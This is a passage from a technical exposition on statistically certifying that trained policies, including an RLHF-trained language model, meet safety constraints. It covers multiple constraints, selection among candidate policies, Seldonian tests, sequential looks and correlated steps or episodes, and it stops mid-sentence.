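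It is usually better to directly count the episodes that violate at least one constraint. Each episode then has a single yes-or-no outcome, so the limit needs only one margin, and the error probability doesn't have to be split across constraints. The limit on $p_{\text{any}}$ is 0.049 if the violations all occurred in the same 10 episodes, and 0.139 if they occurred in 100 different episodes. The sum of the ten limits is the same in both cases because it ignores how the violations overlap.

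The combined count also bounds each constraint separately, because $p_i$ cannot exceed $p_{\text{any}}$. When no violations occur, this bound is tighter than the one from splitting the error budget across separate limits. After 1,000 episodes with no violation of any kind, the Clopper–Pearson limit on $p_{\text{any}}$ is 0.0030, which holds for all ten constraints at once. Ten separate limits with a split budget would each be 0.0053.

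A combined count can hide a rare serious violation behind a frequent minor one. If 200 episodes involve speeding and none causes an injury, the combined Hoeffding limit is 0.239, while the separate limit for injuries is 0.051. A tester can report both kinds of limit by treating the combined count as an eleventh constraint, which increases the margin by less than 0.001.

### Certifying several agents at once

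When several agents share an environment, each may have its own requirement. Adalat and colleagues studied games in which these requirements are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events, such as "reach the goal at some point and never collide". The method translates each formula into a small automaton that processes the episode step by step and ends in an accepting or rejecting state. Each episode therefore gives one yes-or-no outcome per agent, however complicated the formula, so the bound for $m$ constraints applies.

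As with a single policy, the joint certificate requires a fixed profile (one policy for each agent) and fresh independent episodes. The number of episodes and each agent's share of $\delta$ must be set before validation, and the same episodes can be used for all the agents. Because the intervals are two-sided, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2m/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 1,000 episodes, it is 0.049 for three agents and 0.043 for one.

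The experiments covered eight games with two or three players. For each game, the researchers tested agents for 1,000 episodes in each of five training runs, chose the learning method and agent with the best results, then measured that agent again in 1,000 new episodes per run. In six of the eight games, the chosen agent met its objective in more than 90% of the new episodes. The published 95% intervals apply to one agent at a time. For all eight intervals to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the margin would have to grow from 0.043 to 0.054. The interval endpoints are averages over the five training runs, so they do not bound the success probability of any particular run.

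No amount of testing can fix requirements that no stable pair of policies can satisfy. In one game, a guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, and the intruder had to escape with probability at least 0.5. The researchers calculated that the guard could secure a success probability of only about 0.13 against a determined intruder, even though the two requirements look compatible. Although the intruder met its requirement in every test episode, the guard would succeed at most 18% of the time at any near-equilibrium, where neither player could gain more than 0.05 by changing its policy.

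### Choosing the best of many policies

Developers usually train several policies with different settings and random seeds, test them, and keep the best. Suppose they have 100 policies, each with a violation probability of 0.07 per episode, and run 50 separate test episodes for each. A given policy has a $0.93^{50}=2.7\%$ chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 100 shows none is $1-(1-0.027)^{100}$, or 93%.

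The developers will probably pick a policy with no violations in the test and calculate its Clopper–Pearson upper limit at $\delta=0.05$, which is 0.058, below the true violation probability of 0.07. This error would happen 2.7% of the time for a policy chosen in advance, but it happens 93% of the time here, even though every episode was independent and the formula was correct. The guarantee covers only a policy chosen before the test, and these developers used the test results to choose theirs.

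One cure is to treat the candidates like constraints and split $\delta$ among them. With $k$ candidates and $m$ constraints there are $km$ limits, and Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(km/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes per candidate. In the example, each of the 100 policies gets a share of 0.0005, and the limit for a clean record rises from 0.058 to 0.141, safely above 0.07. All 100 limits now hold together with probability at least 95%, so the developers can choose a policy for any reason they like, including its test results.

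The number $k$ must include every policy the developers could have chosen based on the test results, including those they discarded. If a learning algorithm trains on the test data, $k$ is in principle the number of policies the network could represent. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Even if the developers could score all of them on the same recorded scenarios, a Hoeffding margin of 0.05 would require more than four billion scenarios. Learning theorists get better results by replacing the count with a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) does this for constrained problems with infinitely many candidates.

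The other remedy is to test the chosen policy again on data that played no part in choosing it. After choosing a policy, the developers run 50 new episodes. A policy with $p=0.07$ has a 2.7% chance of completing them all without a violation, regardless of how many candidates it was chosen from. The new limit does not depend on $k$ and holds for any selection method.

Screening candidate policies and then testing only the winner usually takes far fewer episodes than splitting $\delta$ among them, because each policy needs its own episodes. To establish a limit of 0.01 on the violation probability with no observed violations, splitting $\delta$ among 100 candidates takes 757 episodes for each, or 75,700 in total. Screening each candidate with 50 episodes and then testing the winner with 299 new ones takes $5{,}000+299=5{,}299$. The difference is smaller for an image classifier, because one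 set of test pictures can score all the candidates, and splitting $\delta$ only raises the size of that set from 299 to 757.

The drawback is that the selected policy may fail its final test. If the developers then test the next-best policy on new data, and continue until one passes, they are again picking the best of many results, so they need to split $\delta$ across these final tests too.

### The Seldonian design

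Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built the separate test into the learning algorithm and called such algorithms Seldonian. The user defines one or more constraints on undesirable behaviour and, for each, sets a maximum probability $\delta_i$ that the algorithm will return a solution that breaks it.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that splits the data into two parts. The algorithm uses the first part to find a single candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass a test on the second part. In that test, it calculates an upper bound for each constraint and returns the candidate only if every bound is within its fixed threshold. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user can keep the existing policy.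 Because the candidate must pass on every constraint, the chance of returning a policy that breaks any of them is at most the largest $\delta_i$, provided the individual bounds are valid.

As with Lu and Yi's final check, a poor search does not weaken the guarantee, but it leads to more refusals or lower rewards. Setting data aside for the test also leaves less data for the search.

Thomas and colleagues tried the design on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin to inject before a meal, and each episode was one day. The constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. A similar algorithm without the safety test, which only penalised low blood sugar in its reward function, often returned policies that violated this constraint. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could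 improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. By the exact binomial formula, zero failures in 200 trials means that its failure rate on this simulator is below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has already trained. Used on its own, the safety test can still approve or reject such a policy, but it cannot repair one that fails.

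### A Seldonian test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the design to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. An episode here is one prompt and one response. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses two scoring models trained on separate human labels, one to estimate how helpful a response is and the other to estimate how harmful it is. The aim is to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below a threshold $\tau$.

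During training, the method uses a more pessimistic version of this constraint, which requires the average score plus a margin to stay below the threshold. The margin is larger than an ordinary confidence margin because training evaluates many versions of the model, and some will by chance look safer than they are. The formal guarantee comes from the final test on held-out data, where the model must pass an upper confidence bound with $\delta=0.1$, and does not depend on the training margin.

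The experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To estimate how often the method returns an unsafe model, the researchers ran it 30 times on the smallest one, each time with $\tau=0$ and a resampled set of 1,000 data points. All 30 resulting models passed the safety test and were also safe when checked on a large held-out set.

If the trials were independent, 30 successes would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% limit that the method guarantees. But all the trials resampled one data set, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The test also never had to reject a model, so a procedure that approved every model would have had the same perfect record.

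A second experiment made the threshold progressively stricter. The researchers trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 samples, kept 4,000 for the safety test, and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that applies the constraint during training but has no final test. Both methods produced models that met the constraint at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. This suggests that the pessimistic training helps, but one run per threshold is too few to estimate how often either method fails.

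A GPT-4-class model also compared the two LLaMA models' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30.

HC-RLHF is what Thomas and colleagues call a "quasi-Seldonian" algorithm, because its $t$-test is approximate. The test bounds the average of a learned model's scores, not how often the language model gives a harmful response. To bound that frequency, a user would need a yes-or-no label for each held-out response and the binomial limit.

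### A long series of updates

A deployed system may go through many rounds of training and testing. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, add up the failure probabilities for a learning algorithm whose policy should be safe after every update. Each update relies on two estimates per constraint, one of the policy's expected cost and one of how that cost changes with the policy's parameters. If each estimate fails with probability at most $\delta$, then all $q$ constraints hold throughout $H$ updates with probability at least $1-2qH\delta$. For 5 constraints and 100 updates, an overall failure probability of 0.05 requires $\delta=0.00005$. The number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, but the designer has to know $H$ in advance.

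An unlimited series needs shares that keep shrinking. With a constant share, the sum eventually exceeds 1 and the guarantee becomes empty. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start from shares of

$$\frac{\delta}{(k+1)(k+2)},\qquad k=0,1,2,\dots$$

The first test gets half the budget $\delta$, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These fractions equal $\frac1{k+1}-\frac1{k+2}$ for $k=0,1,2$. Continuing the pattern forever, all terms in the sum cancel except the leading 1, so an infinite series of tests uses exactly $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 episodes per test, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.043 for the first test and 0.078 for the hundredth.

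Their method, Dejavu, reduces this problem by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. The share is still available if the approval was correct, and if it was wrong, the overall guarantee has already failed, so later tests cannot harm it further. Dejavu also keeps the data after rejecting a candidate, provided nobody uses the data or the test result to train or choose the next one.

Safety can decline gradually even when every update is tested at a valid confidence level, if each policy is compared only with its predecessor. For example, if each test allows the violation probability to rise by up to 0.005, twenty updates could raise it from 0.01 to 0.11 without any test giving a wrong result. *TAME* (2026) identifies this accumulation of losses in self-improvement loops that compare each new version with the current one on several objectives, and proposes comparing it with the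 starting version on each objective instead. A fixed maximum violation probability also prevents the drift.

### Looking at the data more than once

Episodes can take a lot of resources to run, so a tester may want to stop as soon as the results are good enough. Suppose the tester updates the Clopper–Pearson limit at $\delta=0.05$ after every episode and stops once it falls to 0.03 or below. The tester would stop after 99 episodes with no violations, 157 with one, 208 with two or 257 with three.

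If the true violation probability is just above 0.03, the policy has about a 5% chance of having a good enough record to pass at each of these four points. It needs to pass only once, so its chance of passing by episode 257 is about 11%, and that chance keeps growing if the test continues. Fixing the number of episodes in advance avoids this, as does splitting $\delta$ over a planned number of looks. Ten looks give the same margin as ten constraints, which is 0.051 after 1,000 episodes.

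A confidence sequence allows any number of looks. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it as a sequence of intervals that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, contain the true value at all times. For upper limits this means

$$\Pr(p\le U_n\ \text{for every } n\ge 1)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The tester may then stop at any moment, for any reason, and the current limit is valid.

A simple way to build one is to give the look after episode $n$ a share $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the failure probability $\delta$. These shares add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns tests of explanations of how neural networks work, uses this schedule with Hoeffding's inequality. For an upper limit with $\delta=0.05$, the margin at 1,000 episodes is 0.093, more than twice the usual 0.039. The margin is wider than necessary because the schedule counts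 the risk at each look separately, even though the results after 1,000 and 1,001 episodes are almost the same.

Tangri and Calliess use a tighter construction based on betting. To test whether the violation probability could be as high as some value $q$, the tester imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each episode being safe, at odds that would be fair if the probability were $q$. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so if the gambler reaches 20, the tester can rule out $q$ with 95% confidence. The upper limit is the largest $q$ not yet ruled out. Since the 1-in-20 chance covers the whole game, the tester can check the limit after every episode.

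The size of the bets determines how tight the limit is. A gambler who stakes everything each time multiplies the money by $1/(1-q)$ after every safe episode. After 1,000 safe episodes the limit is 0.0030, the same as Clopper–Pearson's, but a single violation would have left the gambler with nothing to bet. A gambler who always stakes half gets a limit of 0.0060 from the same episodes, or 0.0073 if there was one violation. Practical methods adjust the stake to the results so far. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a sequential counterpart to the Clopper–Pearson interval that a simple numerical search can find.

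## Why steps in one trajectory are not independent samples

All the bounds so far count each episode as one observation. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) notes that the Markov property makes the steps of a trajectory dependent. For example, a car that is too close to the lorry in front will almost certainly still be too close a tenth of a second later. If a tester counted each step as an observation, 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would give a million observations, and Hoeffding's margin at $\delta=0.05$ would shrink from 0.039 to 0.0012. That margin would be far too small because the steps are not independent.

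### Where the proof breaks

Let $X_t$ be 1 if step $t$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the per-step violation probability, and let $n$ count steps for now. Hoeffding's proof replaces the mean of a product by the product of the means. For two steps we can calculate exactly what this leaves out. (The proof's free parameter is called $s$ here, because this section needs $\lambda$ for something else.) Since $X_t$ is either 0 or 1, $e^{-sX_t}=1-(1-e^{-s})X_t$, and therefore

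$$\mathbb E\big[e^{s(p-X_1)}e^{s(p-X_2)}\big]=\mathbb E\big[e^{s(p-X_1)}\big]\,\mathbb E\big[e^{s(p-X_2)}\big]+e^{2sp}(1-e^{-s})^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2).$$

The covariance between two steps is positive whenever a violation at one makes a violation at the other more likely. The proof omits these covariances, so its bound on the chance of seeing misleadingly few violations is too small. A run of 10,000 steps has about 50 million pairs of steps, so the omitted covariances can add up to more than all the other terms combined.

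Correlation alone does not bias the empirical violation rate. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means under any dependence, so if every step has violation probability $p$, then $\hat p$ still averages $p$ over many repetitions of the test. What changes is how far it scatters around $p$. If the correlation between two steps depends only on the number of steps $k$ between them, and we write it $R(k)$, then there are $n-k$ pairs at distance $k$, and adding up all the covariances gives

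$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}n\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)R(k)\Big].$$

*Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the variance in this form. The bracketed term equals 1 when the steps are independent and exceeds 1 when the correlations are positive.

### A chain with two states

The simplest model of correlated steps is a chain in which each step is either safe or violating, and the next step's status depends only on the current step's status. Let $p$ be the long-run share of violating steps and $\lambda$ the correlation between the statuses of successive steps. The transition probabilities are then as follows.

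| Present step | Next step safe | Next step violating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | $1-p(1-\lambda)$ | $p(1-\lambda)$ |
| Violating | $(1-p)(1-\lambda)$ | $p+\lambda(1-p)$ |

For positive $\lambda$ there is an easy way to picture this. At each step, the old status carries over with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise the chain draws a new status, which is violating with probability $p$. The correlation between two steps $k$ apart is the chance that no new draw has happened in between, which is $\lambda^k$. In a long run the weights $1-k/n$ hardly matter, and the variance factor becomes a geometric series:

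$$1+2(\lambda+\lambda^2+\lambda^3+\dots)=1+\frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda}=\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

*Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution* (Dekking and Kong, 2011) derives the exact variance for runs of any length, and this factor appears in its leading term. *Hoeffding's Inequality for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning* (Fan, Jiang and Sun, 2021) proves that the same ratio also applies to Hoeffding's inequality for a much larger class of chains.

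The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give $\hat p$ the same variance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by setting the two variances equal, which for the two-state chain gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Here is what 10,000 steps are worth at different correlations, with $p=0.05$ for the last two columns.

| $\lambda$ | Variance factor | Effective sample size | Average length of a violating spell | Chance of no violation in 10,000 steps |
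|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.05 steps | about $10^{-223}$ |
| 0.9 | 19 | 526 | 10.5 steps | about $10^{-22}$ |
| 0.99 | 199 | 50 | 105 steps | 0.6% |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 5 | 1,053 steps | 58% |

A correlation of 0.999 is plausible for a controller that acts ten times a second. It means that a violating spell lasts a little under two minutes on average, and a patch of fog or a badly placed pallet could easily cause a spell that long.

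The number of steps is a poor measure of evidence because it depends on the control rate. Suppose engineers double the rate, so that the same stretch of driving yields 20,000 steps instead of 10,000. The correlation between neighbouring steps rises from 0.99 to $\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$, the variance factor doubles from 199 to 398, and the effective sample size is still 50. Applying Hoeffding's formula to the steps would nevertheless reduce the margin by 29%, although the car has driven no further.

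Negative correlation would help the tester, since violations would be more evenly spread than by chance, but it cannot help much when violations are rare. With $p=0.05$, the lowest correlation that keeps all the transition probabilities non-negative is $-0.053$, which reduces the variance by only 10%.

### A clean run of 10,000 steps

Take the last row of the table, with $p=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.999$, and start the chain from its long-run distribution. For the run to contain no violation, the first step must be safe and the chain must then stay safe through 9,999 transitions:

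$$(1-p)\big(1-p(1-\lambda)\big)^{n-1}=0.95\times0.99995^{9999}\approx0.58.$$

Treating the steps as independent gives a Hoeffding limit of 0.012 for this run, or a Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.0003. Both are well below the true value of 0.05. The method is supposed to fail in at most 5% of tests, but here it fails in at least 58%. If the steps were independent, the probability of such a record would be at most $e^{-50}$ by Hoeffding's inequality. But this chain's safe spells last 20,000 steps on average, so the whole test is only about half as long as an average safe spell.

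If the tester knew that $\lambda=0.999$, the equation above would give a valid limit. Setting its left side to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives 0.27, almost 900 times the naive Clopper–Pearson limit. But a clean run contains no information about $\lambda$, because every outcome is zero and a correlation can't be estimated without variation. The tester has to get $\lambda$ from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how long the causes of a violation usually last.

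The effective sample size matches only the variance, so it does not fully describe the evidence either. Five independent samples with $p=0.05$ would all be safe 77% of the time, compared with 58% for all 10,000 steps of this chain. A clean record over those steps is therefore roughly as strong as evidence from ten independent safe samples. Using $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the Clopper–Pearson formula is thus a rule of thumb without a guarantee.

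*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the same chain to study software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each test is a demand that the software either handles or fails, and the failure probability should be at most $10^{-4}$. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, software that just misses this target has a 0.9999 probability of passing all the tests, however many there are.

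Salako and Zhao also considered an assessor who is almost sure that the tests are independent. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for the software's failure rate and a 5% probability that the outcomes are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence in the $10^{-4}$ target that is compatible with these beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises and then falls towards zero, whereas it would rise towards certainty if independence were assumed. It falls because a very long failure-free record is what one would expect from unreliable software whose outcomes never change, and the worst case assigns the entire 5% to that possibility. The confidence need not fall if the assessor can rule out near-perfect correlation.

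*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a follow-up by the same two researchers, found cases where confidence does not collapse. For software simple enough that it might have no faults, suppose an assessor assigns prior probabilities of 70% to the software having no faults and 5% to positive correlation. By the paper's formula, the assessor ends up with at least 93% confidence after an unlimited number of clean tests. For self-driving cars, where some failures are expected, a record with a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than a perfect one, because a failure followed by a long series of successes is direct evidence that outcomes change, which a perfect record cannot provide.

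The two-state chain is a simplification. Salako and Zhao note that it cannot represent periodic dependence, such as when bad weather is more likely at certain times of the year. For a trained policy, the chance of a violation at the next step will usually depend on speed, position and many other factors, as well as on whether the present step is safe. The calculations above show how badly a step count can mislead, but they should not be used to certify a policy.

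### Runs that start in a safe state

Correlation leaves $\hat p$ unbiased if every step has the same violation probability. But testers usually start a robot in a safe position, and it takes time to reach states where violations are more likely. The early steps are then safer than the long-run average, so $\hat p$ is too low on average as well as more variable.

For a two-state chain that starts safe, Dekking and Kong's formula for the expected number of violations gives

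$$\mathbb E[\hat p]=p\Big(1-\frac{1-\lambda^n}{n(1-\lambda)}\Big).$$

With $p=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.999$, the expected rate is 0.045 in runs of 10,000 steps, 0.018 in runs of 1,000 and 0.0024 in runs of 100. Collecting more short runs doesn't correct this underestimate. A million independent runs of 100 steps would give a very precise estimate of 0.0024, which is about a twentieth of the long-run share $p$.

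The average of 0.0024 is correct for deployed episodes that also start safe and last 100 steps, but not for a system that the operator leaves on all day. A tester who wants the long-run share of steps with violations can discard the beginning of each run, but in this example the violation probability takes about 4,600 steps to come within 1% of its long-run value.

### Counting whole episodes

The simplest way to restore independence is to reset everything between episodes, draw each starting state independently, and record one outcome per episode. Hoeffding's inequality then holds despite correlation within an episode, because its proof requires independence only across episodes. The sample is smaller, however, since 10,000 steps in episodes of length $T=100$ give only 100 observations.

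The sacrifice is often smaller than it appears. Let $n$ count episodes again, and suppose the tester pools all $nT$ steps to estimate the per-step violation probability. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two different steps of the same episode, the variance of the pooled rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{nT}\,\big[1+(T-1)\rho\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the term in brackets the design effect. They face the same problem when they interview whole households, whose members tend to resemble each other. The effective sample size falls from $nT$ at $\rho=0$ to $n$ at $\rho=1$. Because $\rho$ is multiplied by $T-1$, even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when episodes are long. With $\rho=0.01$, the reduction is about half for episodes of 100 steps and about nine tenths for episodes of 1,000 steps.

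For the two-state chain with $\lambda=0.99$ and episodes of 100 steps, $\rho$ is 0.73 and the design effect is 73. If each episode starts independently from the long-run distribution, 100 episodes give as much information as 136 independent steps. Using only one step from each episode gives 100 independent samples, so a tester who ignores the other 9,900 steps loses little. A single run of 10,000 steps would be equivalent to only 50 independent steps, because it has no resets to break up the correlation.

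The tester can get a valid bound on the per-step violation probability without knowing $\rho$. Each episode's fraction of violating steps lies between 0 and 1, these fractions are independent across episodes, and their average equals the pooled rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.122 for 100 episodes, whereas treating their 10,000 steps as independent would give 0.012. If the fractions vary little between episodes, the empirical Bernstein bound can give a smaller margin than Hoeffding's.

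### From steps to episodes

Sometimes an engineer knows the risk of a violation at each step and needs the chance that an episode contains at least one. There are two common formulas for this, and they agree only when the risk is small and the steps are close to independent.

The union bound, which control engineers usually call Boole's inequality, adds up the risks $p_t$ of the individual steps:

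$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_T .$$

It holds however the steps depend on one another. The other formula, $1-(1-p)^T$, assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky. For example, three policies could each have a per-step violation probability of 0.001 in episodes of 100 steps.

| How violations occur | Sum over steps | $1-(1-p)^T$ | True chance of any violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
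| One violating step in 10% of episodes, none in the rest | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Independently at each step | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| In spells (two-state chain, $\lambda=0.99$) | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.002 |

The independence formula is slightly too low for the first policy and 48 times too high for the third. Its dangerous underestimation grows with the risk. If every episode contains exactly one violation at a random step, the per-step probability is 0.01 and the formula gives a 0.63 chance of a violation per episode, but the true chance is 1.

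The formula gives a valid upper bound without assuming independence if $p$ is replaced by $h$, an upper bound on the chance of a violation at the next step after any safe history. The chance of a violation within $T$ steps is then at most $1-(1-h)^T$. An average over test steps does not establish $h$, because the average can be low even if a few histories are very dangerous.

The sum over steps is the expected number of violations, as *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out for a constraint of this kind. It therefore counts every step of a spell, which makes it about 50 times too high for the third policy.

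Counting only the first violation in each episode avoids the overcounting. At most one step can be the first violation, so the per-episode risk is exactly the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the first violation occurs at that step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) builds this into the controller's state. One added variable records whether the trajectory has been safe so far, and another equals 1 only when the first violation occurs. The expected total of the second variable is the probability of ever violating the constraint, and a learning algorithm can treat it like any other cumulative cost.

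Many training methods nevertheless use the sum of the per-step risks, because the exact probability is harder to optimise. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) describes earlier reinforcement learning methods that do this. The result is safe but cautious, and Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) that it is most cautious over long horizons. If the risk is one in a million per step and there are ten steps a second, the sum reaches 1 after about 28 hours, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

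Over an unlimited horizon, the true probability of a violation often reaches 1 as well. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, a system with random disturbances will eventually leave its safe region. But Cordiano and colleagues show that if the disturbances shrink as the system settles down, the probability of a first violation at each step can fall so quickly that the sum over infinitely many steps stays below the allowed risk.

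A tester who can run whole episodes should bound the per-episode risk directly. After 100 episodes of 100 steps each without a violation, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on that risk is 0.030. This is also a valid limit on the per-step violation probability, which cannot exceed the per-episode one. But converting the per-step limit back to a per-episode limit with the union bound would multiply it by 100 and give 3.0, which is uninformative because a probability is at most 1.

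### When episodes depend on each other

Counting episodes instead of steps solves the problem only if the episodes are independent. Salako and Zhao consider independence plausible for a system that rarely has to act and whose internal state and surroundings are reset between demands. A warehouse robot does not fit this description if it begins each run where the last one ended, with the same worn brakes and the same fallen box in the aisle. One failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. In such cases the episodes themselves form a chain, and the earlier variance factor applies to them. If successive episodes follow the two-state chain with a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 of them estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 333 independent episodes would.

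Episodes also become dependent when an agent stores what it learned in one and uses it in later ones. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from dependent records as an open problem for agents built on language models.

Dependence caused by shared scenarios is easier to overlook, because each run may start from a clean reset. Suppose a tester draws 20 road layouts at random and runs the policy 50 times on each. Runs on the same layout tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.2, the design effect is $1+49\times0.2=10.8$, so the 1,000 episodes estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 93 independent ones. If each layout fully determines the outcome, they are equivalent to only 20. The same problem arises with the robot whose calibration decided all the results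 of a session, with ten sessions in place of 20 layouts. More runs on the same layouts would help little, but one run on each of 1,000 randomly drawn layouts would give 1,000 independent episodes.

The calculation is different if the policy will only ever face these 20 layouts, all equally often. The layouts are then fixed rather than randomly sampled from a larger set, so the runs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality applies to all 1,000 runs because it does not require them to have the same violation probability.

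Dependence is worst when a common cause affects every episode at once. Suppose the satellite positioning signal fails on a random 1% of days, and every copy of a policy violates its constraint on those days, while no copy does on other days. The average violation rate is 1%, but the rate on any given day is either 0 or 100%.

A tester who runs 1,000 episodes in one day has a 99% chance of seeing no violations and calculating an upper limit of 0.003 on the violation rate, less than a third of the true average. Running a million episodes that day would lower the limit further without changing the 99% chance. The chance of meeting the condition at least once depends on the number of days tested. It reaches 95% after 299 days, even with only one episode per day.

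An operator who knew the average violation rate exactly could still be unprepared for the number of incidents in a day. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive one episode a day, independent violations at a rate of 1% would produce about 100 incidents a day, nearly always between 70 and 130. The operator could plan for that with tow trucks and insurance. With the common cause, the same fleet has no incidents on 99 days out of 100 and 10,000 on the other. The margin for a finite number of deployed episodes became negligible for a large fleet because the episodes were assumed to be independent. With the common cause, a larger fleet does not bring the day's rate closer to 1%.

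## Bounds that allow for correlation over time

Some systems have no natural episodes. A power-grid controller may run for months without a reset, which gives its tester one long record of dependent steps instead of many independent runs. The tester has to know something about how quickly the influence of past steps fades to derive an upper limit on the long-run violation rate from that record. The methods below need this knowledge in different forms, and some do not bound the long-run rate.

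### Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains

A fixed policy and its environment form a Markov chain, provided that the state $S_t$ includes everything that affects what happens next. For a policy with memory, that includes the contents of the memory. Let $p$ be the long-run share of steps that violate the constraint, and let

$$\lambda=\sup_{g,h}\ \mathrm{Corr}\big(g(S_t),\,h(S_{t+1})\big),$$

which is the largest correlation that any function of the present state can have with any function of the next. Independent steps have $\lambda=0$. If the present state fully determines some feature of the next one, $\lambda=1$. The difference $1-\lambda$ is the absolute spectral gap. In the two-state chain, $\lambda$ is the correlation between the statuses of successive steps, as before.

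Fan and colleagues proved that if $\lambda<1$ and the chain starts in its long-run distribution, then

$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge\varepsilon)\le\exp\Big(-2\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,n\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

For $\lambda=0$ this is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

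With 10,000 steps, $\lambda=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.17 instead of 0.012. Getting back to 0.012 would take 199 times as many steps, or about two million. For $m$ constraints, the union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(m/\delta)$. The same $\lambda$ applies to every constraint because it is a property of the chain. With ten constraints, the margin rises to 0.23.

The proof has to replace the factoring step, which fails for dependent samples. Fan and colleagues compare the chain with a simpler one that keeps its current state with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a new state from the long-run distribution. They then show that the worst case among these simpler chains has only two states, so the two-state chain gives a valid factor for every chain with the same $\lambda$. No smaller factor would work in general, because at $p=1/2$ the variance of the two-state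 chain grows by a factor of $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ in long runs.

The same paper has a version that does not penalise negative correlation and can give a smaller factor. Huang and Li (2024), in *Bernstein-type inequalities for Markov chains and Markov processes*, point out a possible gap in that version's proof, but their objection does not affect the inequality above.

### Mixing time

The spectral gap can be zero even when a system's past soon stops affecting its state. For example, if the state is the last two results of repeated fair coin tosses, the newer result in one state is the older result in the next. This makes $\lambda=1$ and the bound useless, although states two tosses apart are independent. Consecutive states also overlap in this way when a policy takes the last few camera images as input.

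The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ handles such cases better. It is the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its probability under the chain's long-run distribution. For the pairs of coin tosses, $t_{\text{mix}}=2$.

Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, cuts the chain into pieces about as long as the mixing time and shows that the dependence between pieces dies out geometrically. For an empirical violation rate, the resulting margin is at most

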